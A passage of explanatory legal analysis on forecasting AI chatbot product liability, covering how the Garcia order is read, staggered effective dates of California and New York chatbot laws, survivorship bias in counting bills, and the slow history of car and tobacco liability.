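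Even lawyers write headlines that mistake a trial ruling for law. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is about Judge Conway's order in *Garcia*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the order left open whether the chatbot was a product, while National Law Review describes it as treating the app as one. The order should add nothing to a count of states, because lawyers can read it both ways and the case settled.

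A law can take effect years after it is signed. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law in September 2026, but most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, and California's law on independent verifiers of AI systems starts in 2028. New York gave companies about two months to prepare for its October law, which LaCasse calls a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Some laws also expire, so the number in force can fall without a legislative vote. California's ban on toys with companion chatbots, for example, runs from 2027 to the start of 2031.

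Reasoning only from successes is the hardest error to notice, because failed efforts leave no statute or landmark case to study. The median of three years in the table above, for example, excludes the general products liability bills that came before about eight Congresses between 1982 and 1998, none of which became law. One remedy is to count failed attempts too. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives such a bill an estimated one-in-ten chance of becoming law in each new Congress.

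Forecasting one liability change from the success of another can be off by decades, as cars and cigarettes show. In 1968, five years after *Greenman*, a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes, because crashes are foreseeable. Smokers had been suing since 1954, but according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, two waves of their suits won no payment from the companies. A jury awarded Rose Cipollone's family $400,000 in 1988, but they lost it on appeal. The first lung cancer verdict to survive every appeal came in 1996, nearly thirty years after the car ruling.
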